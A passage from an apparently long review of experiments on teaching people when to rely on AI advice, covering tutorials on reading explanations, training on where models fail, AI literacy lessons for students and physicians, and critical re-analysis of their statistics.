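On the last six questions, neither the tutorial nor the highlights significantly improved accuracy (*p* = .12 and .15) or any measure of reliance, and they did not work better together. The tutorial's effect was closest to significant for how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (*p* = .031), but He and colleagues had set a threshold of .0125 because they were testing four hypotheses. Across the two main sets of questions, people got 56.9% right after seeing the AI's advice, but would have got 66.7%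 right by always following it.

He and colleagues then looked separately at people who had misjudged their score on the first six questions. Among those who had the tutorial, 50 had overestimated their score and 37 had underestimated it.

| | Overrated: before | Overrated: after | Underrated: before | Underrated: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
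| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 60% | 57% | 68% | 70% |

People who had overrated themselves got somewhat better, though none of their gains met the stricter threshold. People who had underrated themselves got much worse on the first three measures, and these changes were significant. He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped the first group and may have harmed the second, and that the two effects cancelled out. They suggest that the second group became overconfident, or lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes.

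A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. A score on six questions depends heavily on luck, and people who get lucky are more likely to have underestimated their score. Suppose everyone has the same 57% chance of getting a question right and guesses that they got three of the six. Those who got four or more would count as having underrated themselves. They would average 74% on the first set and, without any change in ability or attitude, 57% on the next. The people who actually underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The same process would raise the scores of people who had overrated themselves.

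If people had lost faith in the AI, they should also have agreed with it less, but those who had underrated themselves agreed with it about as often as they had earlier (68% before and 70% after). People judged their own scores more accurately after the tutorial, with the average error falling from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but regression to the mean also affects this finding. He and colleagues selected people for this analysis because their first estimates were wrong, so their next estimates were likely to be closer even without the tutorial.

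The untrained half of the experiment could show whether the tutorial harmed people who had underrated themselves. If such people fell just as far without the tutorial, it did no harm. He and colleagues published their data, so anyone could make this comparison. Until someone does, the overall result is more reliable because it compares trained and untrained people.

### Introducing explanations to health workers

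Online participants may have little reason to study an explanation carefully, whereas a therapist might use an AI tool for years. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals, mostly stroke therapists, and four students about how to introduce such a tool. Everyone saw the same material, with no randomisation, so the interviews can show what confused people but not whether the teaching worked.

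The AI assesses each exercise done by a person recovering from a stroke, checking whether they achieved the full range of motion, moved smoothly and avoided compensating with other parts of the body. The material covered the tool's purpose, how the model learned from 300 recorded exercises, how accurate it was and, finally, three types of explanation: feature importance, counterfactuals and similar examples. To show why explanations matter, it used the example of a model that recognised huskies by the snow in the background.

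After hearing how the model works, but before the part on explanations, participants saw the measurements for a new exercise and predicted the AI's three judgements. Three of the 16 got all three right, nine got two, two got one and two got none. Together they got 29 of 48 predictions right, while guessing yes or no would get about 24. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues thought participants generally followed the main ideas, but that doesn't mean they could predict what the AI would do. The therapist who reported the most experience with technology got all three wrong.

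Each type of explanation raised different questions:

- With feature importance, some participants didn't know how to read the bar chart or what its red and blue bars meant.
- With counterfactuals, several understood the idea but not how to use it to check whether the AI was right.
- With similar examples, which most found easiest, people wanted to know how the AI chose them. One asked whether the colour of a patient's clothes could affect the choice.

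The question about clothes is a good one because it tests whether the model relies on something irrelevant, as the husky model did. The confusion over counterfactuals is harder to deal with. A tutorial can explain a chart's colours in a sentence, but people need practice on cases where the answer is known to learn to judge an AI's answer from an explanation.

Most participants also found it hard to say what accuracy score would be good enough, though nine of the 16 named a figure between 80% and 90%. The material reported scores of 77% to 82% on a standard measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Another participant would accept 70% to 80% if therapists made the final assessment, but wanted at least 95% if the AI worked alone. Several wanted to know how often the AI agreed with therapists compared with how often therapists agreed with one another. Many also asked for a trial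 period, because they come to trust colleagues by working with them and expected to judge an AI the same way. A trial with feedback would give them practice that a presentation can't, though Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

### How rarely researchers vary the tutorial

Training before the task is common in studies of explanations, but researchers usually give it to everyone. In a survey table, Ma classified 29 studies by what they varied. Ten compared people who saw explanations with people who saw none or saw meaningless ones. Only two were listed under tutorials, Lai and colleagues' experiments and a loan study by Chromik and colleagues, and the loan study had no untrained group. The survey dates from 2022, and the table covers only part of the literature.

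Liu and colleagues' experiments show how this can make the effect of explanations hard to isolate. Participants who were given explanations began by studying five or six explained samples. After each one, they answered a quiz by picking a feature that counted for the prediction and one that counted against it. People who worked without AI throughout saw only two samples, with no explanations or quiz. If the groups with explanations had done better, the cause could have been the explanations, the extra samples or the quiz. A group that had explanations on screen but saw only two samples beforehand, without explanations or a quiz, would have helped to separate these causes.

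Their design partly tests the tutorial, because one group studied the explained samples and then worked without help. In one of the tasks about defendants, the model had been trained only on people aged 25 and over. On younger defendants, people who saw two plain samples were 0.9 points more accurate than the AI, while those who studied six explained samples were slightly less accurate than the AI. Neither difference was significant. These results show no sign that the longer tutorial helped, but even the model was right only 55% of the time on these cases, so there was little to teach.

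Few, if any, experiments from 2025 and 2026 randomly assign a tutorial on reading explanations. Rawshan and colleagues gave all their participants a tutorial on the display, then asked questions to check that they had understood it. Baer and colleagues tested comprehension before assigning people to groups and removed anyone who failed twice. These are sensible ways to make sure people can do the task, but they also remove the people who most need teaching, so explanations may look easier to use than they would be for a typical newcomer.

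Other recent experiments vary something close to a tutorial. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) gave everyone ten practice tasks and varied what the AI communicated about its strengths and weaknesses. *Transferable XAI* (2026), with 222 participants, varied the explanations themselves to test whether people could apply what they had learned about one subject to another. People whose explanations linked the two subjects remembered the important factors in the new one significantly better. Tutorial experiments could usefully measure this kind of transfer, since a good tutorial should also prepare people for cases unlike its examples.

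*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) found that explanations significantly improved human-resources managers' opinions of a recruiting tool only among managers with at least moderate knowledge of AI. Managers with little knowledge gave only slightly higher ratings, and the difference was not significant. This suggests that training might help, but the more knowledgeable managers already knew about AI before the study, and teaching the others might not have had the same effect. The ratings also measured what managers thought of the screen, not whether they understood it.

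A proper test needn't be expensive. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) randomly assigned 151 people to a three-minute lesson or a comparison group, then gave everyone the same 18 questions. The lesson was about threats such as phishing messages written by AI, but the design would suit a lesson on coloured words equally well. To separate learning to read the explanation from learning to spot a fake, a third group could study the same sample reviews and answers without the colours.

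## Randomised tests of training on where the model fails

The hotel tutorials taught people about fake reviews and coloured words, but not when to overrule the AI. Training on where the model fails teaches this directly. A user might learn that the AI answers questions about politics better than they do but questions about plants worse. They don't need to know why it does worse on plants.

The AI's accuracy matters relative to the user's. If the AI gets 70% of plant questions right and the user gets 50%, the user should still accept its answers, even if plants are its worst subject. The AI's errors also have to fall into kinds that a person can recognise without knowing the answer. For example, a user can tell that a question is about plants, but can't use an overall error rate of one in seven to pick out the wrong answers.

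### Choosing examples by predicting what people will learn

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used a mathematical model of the learner to choose training examples. In this model, people begin with a habit, such as using the AI's answer whenever they feel unsure, and each training example changes that habit only for cases that seem similar to the example.

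Let *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) be the similarity between a new case *z* and training example *i*, and let γᵢ be the threshold above which the person applies what they learned from that example. If no example is similar enough, the person falls back on the habit. If several are, the person decides by a weighted vote among them, with each example's weight equal to its similarity.

Suppose a person has learned from an example about pop musicians to use the AI, and from an example about playwrights to answer alone. A new question about an opera singer has a similarity of 0.8 to the musician example and 0.6 to the playwright example. If both examples pass their thresholds, the person uses the AI, because the musician example is more similar. If the threshold for the musician example were 0.85, only the playwright example would count, and the person would answer alone. The decision therefore depends on how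 widely the person applies each lesson, as well as on what the lesson taught.

The program that chooses the examples needs a collection of cases for which it can estimate whether the user or the AI is more likely to be right. It starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the example and threshold that would most reduce the imagined learner's errors. In the strict version, the same decision must be best for every case above the threshold. Like the widest-coverage method of choosing hotel reviews, this version is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement, but here the guarantee holds only for learners who behave as the model assumes.

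Simulated learners who did behave that way improved quickly. Four examples raised their accuracy at classifying small photographs from 91.0% to 96.3%. Perfect decisions about when to use the AI would have given 97.9%. In another simulation, learners were 17 points below the ideal without training. After 30 examples, they were 6 points below if the program had information about their own strengths and 13 points below if it didn't. Mozannar and colleagues lacked this information about the people in their experiment, so they tested a weaker version of the method.

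### Nine lessons about a simulated AI

The 150 participants, in three groups of 50, answered questions about Wikipedia passages from which the researchers had removed a helpful sentence. They could answer themselves or press a button to let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Failure training consisted of nine questions on nine of the topics, each with four steps:

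1. Participants answered the question or pressed the button.
2. They saw the right answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have used the AI.
3. They saw two more questions, one just inside the region where the lesson applied and one just outside it, along with the region's most important words.
4. They wrote down a rule about when to use the AI.

Their rules stayed on screen during a test of 15 new questions, but the AI's answers didn't appear. Another group trained on examples chosen with LIME, without the third step. The untrained group could see the AI's answers before deciding whether to use them. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer matches the correct wording.

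| | Failure training | LIME examples | No training, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when answering alone | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when using the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions given to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

Failure training did not improve overall scores. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the untrained group had an advantage because it could see the AI's answers. The groups therefore differed in two ways, which makes the comparison hard to interpret in either direction.

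Trained people scored significantly higher when they answered alone. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that trained people knew better when to rely on themselves. But the researchers also suspect that people who could see the AI's answer pressed the button when it matched their own, to save effort. That would move easy questions from one row of the table to the other and make the untrained group look worse at answering alone.

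Trained people showed little sign of knowing when to use the AI. They scored 51%, while someone who pressed the button at random would score about 47%, because the AI was right on seven of the 15 questions.

Half of the trained group wrote accurate rules, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants". Others wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, and 11 people wrote something irrelevant, such as "AI focus on the institution". Significantly fewer people in the LIME group wrote accurate rules (14 of 50), so the extra step or the choice of examples helped people find the pattern.

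People who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the trained group. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that training works when people draw the right lessons. But people who write accurate rules may simply be more careful readers, who would have scored higher even without training. They also used the rules poorly, scoring only 53 on the questions they gave to the AI, with the rules in front of them.

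### Writing the lessons for the user

If half of users can't find the pattern, a designer can state it for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had a program find the patterns and describe them in plain language.

The program starts from records of how people already behave. For the main task, 25 people looked at blurred photographs taken from cars and judged whether they contained a traffic light, both with and without an AI. The program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar photographs close together. It then searches for regions in which people should change how they use the AI. A case with embedding *e* and AI output *a* belongs to a region if

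‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < γ

Here *c* is the region's centre, γ its radius, and *w* a set of weights that stretch or shrink each dimension. Each region comes with advice either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The value of the advice is

*G* = Σ (error under people's present habits − error if they follow the advice)

with the sum taken over all cases in the region. Suppose people misjudge 30 of 100 night-time photographs, while the AI misjudges 18. Advice to use the AI is worth 12 correct answers. If people already used the AI on every one of these photographs, the same advice would be sound but worth nothing. The method therefore looks for mistaken habits, which may not be where the AI makes the most errors.

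Regions also have to be teachable. In one test of the method, each region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the cases, and the same decision had to be best for at least 80% of the cases in it. The program adds regions one at a time, and only if the new region is valuable enough.

A language model then writes a description from captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it. The program finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the captions, and asks for a new description. For a region of empty highways at night, the first description didn't mention the lack of traffic. The program found a busy city street at night as a counterexample, and later descriptions called the highway uncongested.

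In training, participants judged a photograph from each of the ten regions and learned whether they and the AI were right. After each photograph, they saw the region's description, the advice, how accurate people and the AI were there, and a gallery of similar photographs. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

### A gain on traffic lights but not on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on a task involving traffic lights, with 50 people per group and 20 photographs per condition. They repeated most of the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, using the language model GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence reason for each answer.

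| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons, then recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice with feedback, no descriptions | 80.4% | – |

On traffic lights, people who had the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people who hadn't (*p* = .042 after correction for multiple tests). They were also more accurate than the AI alone, which is rare for human-AI teams. Everyone had read a card listing the AI's accuracy overall and on several kinds of photograph, so even the untrained group was better informed than most, and the lessons apparently added something beyond those figures. The card listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on photographs with more than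 five traffic lights, for example, but only 62% on those with one to four.

It is less clear what the descriptions added. One group practised on examples from regions found by an older method and was told whether they and the AI were right, but saw no descriptions or advice. Its improvement of 3.2 points was not statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues infer that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the descriptions may have contributed nothing. Nobody was tested without the AI after the lessons, so trained people may also have become better at spotting traffic lights themselves.

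Showing the advice during the task, instead of teaching it beforehand, did not significantly improve accuracy on traffic lights. On exam questions, it lowered accuracy by five points, which was not significant after correction (*p* = .10), and added about six seconds per question.

The lessons made no difference to how people did on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already spot many of GPT-3.5's errors from its explanations, since it sometimes wrote that the question couldn't be answered. The AI was also 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so "use the AI" was the right advice for most questions, and people who used it without training were already doing slightly better than the AI alone.

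### Exercises in correcting the AI

A simpler kind of training teaches people that the AI and its explanations can both be wrong, and has them practise finding the mistakes. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 people and the fake hotel reviews. Participants judged ten reviews, did eight exercises, and judged ten more. They judged each of the 20 reviews alone, then saw the AI's answer with ten coloured words and could revise their first answer. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set.

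In the exercises, participants recoloured any words they thought the AI had marked wrongly and decided whether its answer was correct. They then learned whether the AI was right and which words they had missed. The AI was wrong in four of the eight exercises. The coloured words were helpful in half of the exercises the AI got right and half of those it got wrong, and unhelpful in the rest.

One group (60 people) saw the AI's strengths first, another (58) saw its weaknesses first, and a third (59) did the exercises in random order. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews as ordinary cases, without corrections or feedback.

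| | All three trained groups: before | After | Weaknesses first: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 68% | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |

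The exercises did not help people rely on the AI more appropriately. Trained people became significantly less accurate, and they switched to the AI's answer less often, even though the AI was right more often than they were. They were no better at resisting its wrong answers.

He and colleagues suspect that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses put people off, because reliance fell most in the group that saw the weaknesses first. But after the exercises, that group relied on the AI no less than the others did, and its figures were within one point of those for all the trained groups combined on every measure. Its reliance fell further because it had started higher, and that initial difference must be due to chance because no one had yet seen an exercise.

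The other comparisons don't support the explanation either. The changes in accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the control group. In the final set of reviews, 14 people in the strengths-first group got at least 80% right without simply copying the AI, compared with nine in each of the other trained groups. He and colleagues see this as partial support for an effect of order, but 11 people in the control group also did so, and differences of this size often arise by chance. The exercises may not have caused the fall in accuracy, since the change in the control group was not significantly different. People may have been tired, as the session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30.

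If the exercises did reduce reliance, the number of AI errors in them is a more likely reason than their order. For all three trained groups, the AI was wrong in half of the exercises but only a fifth of the test reviews. Someone who took the exercises as typical would have concluded that the AI was right only half the time. But the evidence for this explanation is also weak, because trained people's estimates of how many of the last ten answers the AI had got right barely changed, from about 6.0 before the exercises to 5.9 afterwards.

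The corrections may also have taught the wrong lesson. The researchers decided which colours were right by following the written guidelines for spotting fake reviews. In one exercise, the AI had marked "Hotel" as a sign of a fake, and the feedback said the word should be neutral. But if "Hotel" did push the model towards "fake", the colour was correct. Participants were learning which words should influence a model, and that is little help in predicting when this one fails.

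### Who can use a lesson about the model's limits

Teaching people where a model fails helps only those who can do better than the model in those cases. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, Chiang and Yin (2022) randomly varied whether laypeople had a tutorial, whether it was interactive, and whether it covered machine learning in general or the model they were about to use. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task themselves. None of the tutorials changed reliance on the model among people who were worse at the task.

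This result comes from a subgroup, so it needs to be replicated, but it makes sense because a person who can't do the task gains little from learning that the AI can't do it either. It may also explain why the exercises with hotel reviews had so little effect, since most people can barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones.

### Rules compared with examples

*Explicit Rule Learning* (Linja, 2023), a doctoral thesis, compared written rules with examples alone. In four experiments with 45 to 58 students each, participants predicted how a model would label handwritten digits, half of which it got wrong. A rule card stated, for instance, that the model often reads a 4 with a closed top as a 9. The card also showed digits that did and didn't fit the rule, and gave the rule's success rate. When practising with feedback, participants predicted the model's answer and then learned whether they were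 right and which rule applied.

Each student had a different kind of training for each of four pairs of digits. In the first experiment, which used only examples, students predicted 51% to 56% of the model's answers correctly, little better than guessing. The later experiments added rules.

| Correct predictions | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65% | 73% | 74% |
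| Examples only | 69% | 81% | – |
| Rule card only | – | – | 85% |
| Practice with feedback | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | 73% | 92% | 91% |

Rules with practice beat examples in both experiments that compared them. In the third experiment, the rule cards showed the same digits as the examples-only training, so the choice of digits doesn't explain the 11-point advantage. Practice without the card also worked well, but its feedback repeated the rules, so these results can't show how much people would learn from feedback that gave only the right answers.

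The high scores were largely due to how Linja chose the test digits. From the third experiment on, every test digit fitted exactly one rule, and even untrained students did better than before. The rules were much less reliable on a broader set of digits. One rule was that the model labels closed zeros as 0 and open zeros as 6. Linja checked this on 200 zeros, and the model labelled 60 of the 100 closed ones as 0 and 78 of the 100 open ones as 6. Someone who followed the rule perfectly would therefore have predicted (60 + 78) / 200 = 69% of the labels correctly, compared with the 92% that students achieved on the selected digits.

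Predicting the model's label also differs from using the model. Most people can read a handwritten 4, so even without training they would notice that the label "9" was wrong. Prediction is more useful when a mistake is dangerous and the user has to act before it happens.

Linja's fifth experiment used such a case, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a system that steers the car while a human driver supervises. The rules came from 273 problems that drivers had described on social media. One rule was that the car tends to drive in the middle of residential roads without lane markings. Each of 47 students learned two of four rules, then watched 12 videos that stopped at a critical moment and wrote down what they thought would happen next. They scored 30% higher on the rules they had learned.

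Average trust in the system fell from 3.07 before the training to 2.87 after it and 2.70 after the test. Linja had expected this because the training showed the system failing. But everyone had some training, so the fall may have come from watching the car make mistakes rather than from learning rules about them. Lower trust may also be appropriate for someone who has to supervise such a car. The experiment didn't test whether students would take over at the right moment.

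### Why some training worked

Feedback can't explain why some of this training succeeded, because the unsuccessful training also included feedback. People who corrected hotel reviews, answered Wikipedia questions or studied for the exam questions all found out whether the AI was right. Feedback may still be necessary. In Linja's fourth experiment, adding practice to the rule card raised scores from 85% to 91%.

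A rule that people can apply looks more important. The lessons on traffic lights and digits told people which kinds of case to watch for. The hotel exercises didn't, because He and colleagues had not linked the AI's errors to any particular kind of review, so participants could learn that the AI fails but not on which reviews. The AI's errors on the Wikipedia questions did follow a pattern, but people had to find it themselves, and half of them couldn't.

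A clear rule isn't enough if people have nothing to gain from it, as with the exam questions, or don't follow it, as with the Wikipedia questions. The best evidence that stating rules helps comes from experiments where people predicted a model's answers. In the one experiment where training significantly improved real decisions, it is unclear how much the written descriptions contributed.

None of these experiments varied how typical the training examples were. The hotel reviews would suit such an experiment. One group could do exercises in which the AI was wrong as often as in the test, and another could do exercises in which it was wrong half the time. Half of each group could also learn a rule about which reviews the AI gets wrong. If the hotel exercises failed because they contained too many errors, the more typical set should help even without the rule.

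The traffic-light result most needs replication, since it rests on 50 people per group and a *p*-value just below .05. No replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Unlike a tutorial on reading coloured words, the training describes where one model does better or worse than a particular group of people. A new version of the model could therefore make the lessons wrong, and the designers would have to identify those areas again.

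## Trials of general AI training and warnings

Schools and hospitals usually teach what educators call AI literacy. This covers general topics, such as what a chatbot is, why it makes mistakes and how to check its answers, rather than one model's weak spots.

The trials of general AI training test how people use AI advice, mostly from chatbots, rather than how well they read explanations of a model's workings. A newcomer can't learn from a lesson on chatbots what it means when an explanation colours the word "Chicago" red. The habit of checking might carry over, though these trials didn't test for that. Chatbots often show their working, and someone who learns to look for a false step in it might also look more carefully at a row of coloured words.

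### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The full text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its errors and gave tips on using it. The control group read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good for. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

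Everyone then did eight maths puzzles meant for children about five years younger. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students chose whether to use it, and those who declined picked from four other answers.

A careful reader could have found the mistakes. One puzzle gave the ages of four people as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's solution listed one of them as 6. In another, about finding the heaviest of several objects, the solution gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams. Twenty-one of the 36 students accepted the first solution and 19 accepted the second. Across all four puzzles, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong solutions.

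Students who read the full text followed 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the control group, but this difference wasn't significant. They rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a significant difference (*p* = .025). So the text increased under-reliance without clearly reducing over-reliance.

The trial was too small to show that the text had no effect on over-reliance. Given the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru suggest a larger trial would probably not find a large effect, but their data don't rule one out. They also mention an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

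Puppart and Aru find the rise in under-reliance hard to explain. They doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, because that should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance may in fact have fallen. Across all eight puzzles, students who read the full text followed 56% of the solutions, compared with 68% in the control group. Both results are uncertain enough to be consistent with an equal drop of 12 points for right and wrong solutions.

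There is no sign that the text made students better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The control group followed right solutions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Among students who had read the full text, the gap was 14 points, but with so few students, this difference could be due to chance.

Two features of the design may have exaggerated the harm. First, when students declined a solution, the four remaining answers never included ChatGPT's. A student who declined a right solution to work out the puzzle alone could therefore no longer give the right answer, and counted as under-reliant. Second, Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds, but nobody for skimming the introduction. This may have left more patient students in the trained group, and students who took longer over their decisions rejected more solutions, both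 right and wrong. However, the two groups spent about the same time on their decisions.

Scepticism also couldn't help these students much, because most couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. When they rejected a wrong solution, they found the right answer in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On average they got 43% of the puzzles right, whereas they would have got 50% by accepting every solution.

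### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French school with pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then practised in small groups on exercises that each had a goal and a prompt (the request a user types into a chatbot). They predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and changed the prompt or asked a further question if necessary. The later test covered different subjects but had pupils follow much the same steps.

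Two days later, these pupils and a control group that had not attended the workshop worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained all the necessary information, and three left out something important, so the chatbot's answer was likely to be generic or incomplete. The pupils didn't know this. They used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged the chatbot's answer, asked more questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

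| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The clearest difference was that pupils who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions about twice as often after accepting a poor prompt (*p* < .001). The main analysis didn't cover follow-up questions after good prompts, so it is unclear whether these pupils noticed that an answer was inadequate or had simply got into the habit of asking more.

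The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are better evidence that the workshop taught them to discriminate. Both groups judged answers more accurately after good prompts than after poor ones, but the difference was larger in the workshop group (*p* = .012). To protect the pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues didn't collect the conversations, so they couldn't check each judgement against the answer the pupil had seen. They relied instead on separate checks showing that poor prompts usually led to poor answers.

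The evidence on choosing prompts is weaker. Workshop pupils accepted significantly fewer poor prompts, but they may have become equally wary of good ones. Clerc and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how well pupils distinguished good prompts from poor ones (*p* = .15). Still, the workshop may have taught pupils how to improve a prompt. Control pupils tended to do worse when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, while workshop pupils did not.

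Classes attended the workshop according to their timetables, so this wasn't a randomised trial. The two groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but Clerc and colleagues had no measure of the pupils' ability in science. The analysis also treats pupils as independent, although classmates share teachers and lessons. One unusually good class could have produced part of the difference between the groups, especially in the final scores, where the difference was small and only just significant (*p* = .040).

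The trial also lost many pupils. It began with 162, but 27 who had attended the workshop missed the test, and Clerc and colleagues excluded another 19 who hadn't finished all six problems. Absence alone removed about a quarter of the workshop group. If less motivated pupils were more likely to stay away, the workshop would look better than it was. This bias may be smaller than it appears, because the control group had only one session and pupils who missed it were probably never counted. Absence may therefore have removed less motivated pupils from both groups. The difference in follow-up questions seems too large for either problem to explain fully, but either could easily account for the 1.1-point difference in final scores.

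### Two trials with trained physicians

Two trials in Pakistan, both by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, involved much longer training. Physicians had about 20 hours of teaching on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. The researchers then gave them up to six written patient cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. Expert graders scored the physicians' proposed diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their suggested next steps.

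*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial that ran from December 2024 to May 2025, randomly assigned 60 trained physicians to work with or without the language model GPT-4o. Of these, 58 completed the trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 trained physicians in the summer of 2025, all of whom could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases.

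| Comparison | Average scores | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o or without it | 71.4% and 42.6% | +27.5 points | 22.8 to 32.2 |
| Flawed advice or error-free advice | 73.3% and 84.9% | −14.0 points | −19.7 to −8.3 |

Neither trial measured the effect of training, because neither had an untrained group. In the trial that found a 27.5-point gain, every participant was to receive training first, according to the public registration by Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. The physicians who scored 42.6% had therefore had the same lessons as those who scored 71.4%, and the gain came from access to GPT-4o. The summary of a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, instead attributes the gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention".

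*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), an American trial, found that access to GPT-4 raised the scores of 50 physicians with no special training by only 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The lack of training may explain the small gain, but the trial did not test this.

AI help may have raised scores more in the Pakistani trial because physicians there had far more room to improve. Without AI, they averaged 43%, while physicians in the American trial had a median of 74%. With AI, the scores were much closer, with an average of 71% in Pakistan and a median of 76% in the United States, so the untrained American group did at least as well as the trained Pakistani one. The participants and models also differed, so comparing the two trials can't show what 20 hours of training added.

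Training did not give the Pakistani physicians the full benefit of GPT-4o either. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). Yet LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, reports that physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi says the model seems to have missed warning signs and contextual details in those cases. Physicians could therefore have outscored the model if they had known when to overrule it.

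The second trial shows that AI errors can still lower the scores of physicians who have been trained to look for them. The training may still have reduced the loss. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points with the same flawed advice, it prevented nearly half of that loss, but if they would have lost only 14, it prevented none.

It is also unclear how much the errors misled the physicians. The researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations too readily. But the comparison group received correct advice, so even a physician who ignored every error would have had less help. The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, physicians scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. In the first trial, physicians without GPT-4o scored 27.5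 points lower per case than those with it. Physicians in the second trial may therefore have done about as badly on the cases with errors as they would have with no advice.

This comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in the second trial consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no third group without recommendations, so its results can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of good advice. The summary of Qazi's talk nevertheless describes the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians".

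To test whether training protects physicians, researchers would have to give error-free or flawed advice to both trained and untrained physicians. The training works if flawed advice harms the trained physicians' performance less. Peking University Third Hospital's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians*, a planned trial in China, would at least examine training as well as access to a language model. Other researchers still train everyone first, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of on-screen prompts with 72 physicians.

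### Asking people to be distrustful

A warning takes much less time than 20 hours of training, and chatbots already display one when they tell users to check the answers. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this kind of warning on 131 people across four experiments. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated images. Everyone first did the task alone, then did it again at least a day later with advice from a simulated AI, which gave a label but no explanation.

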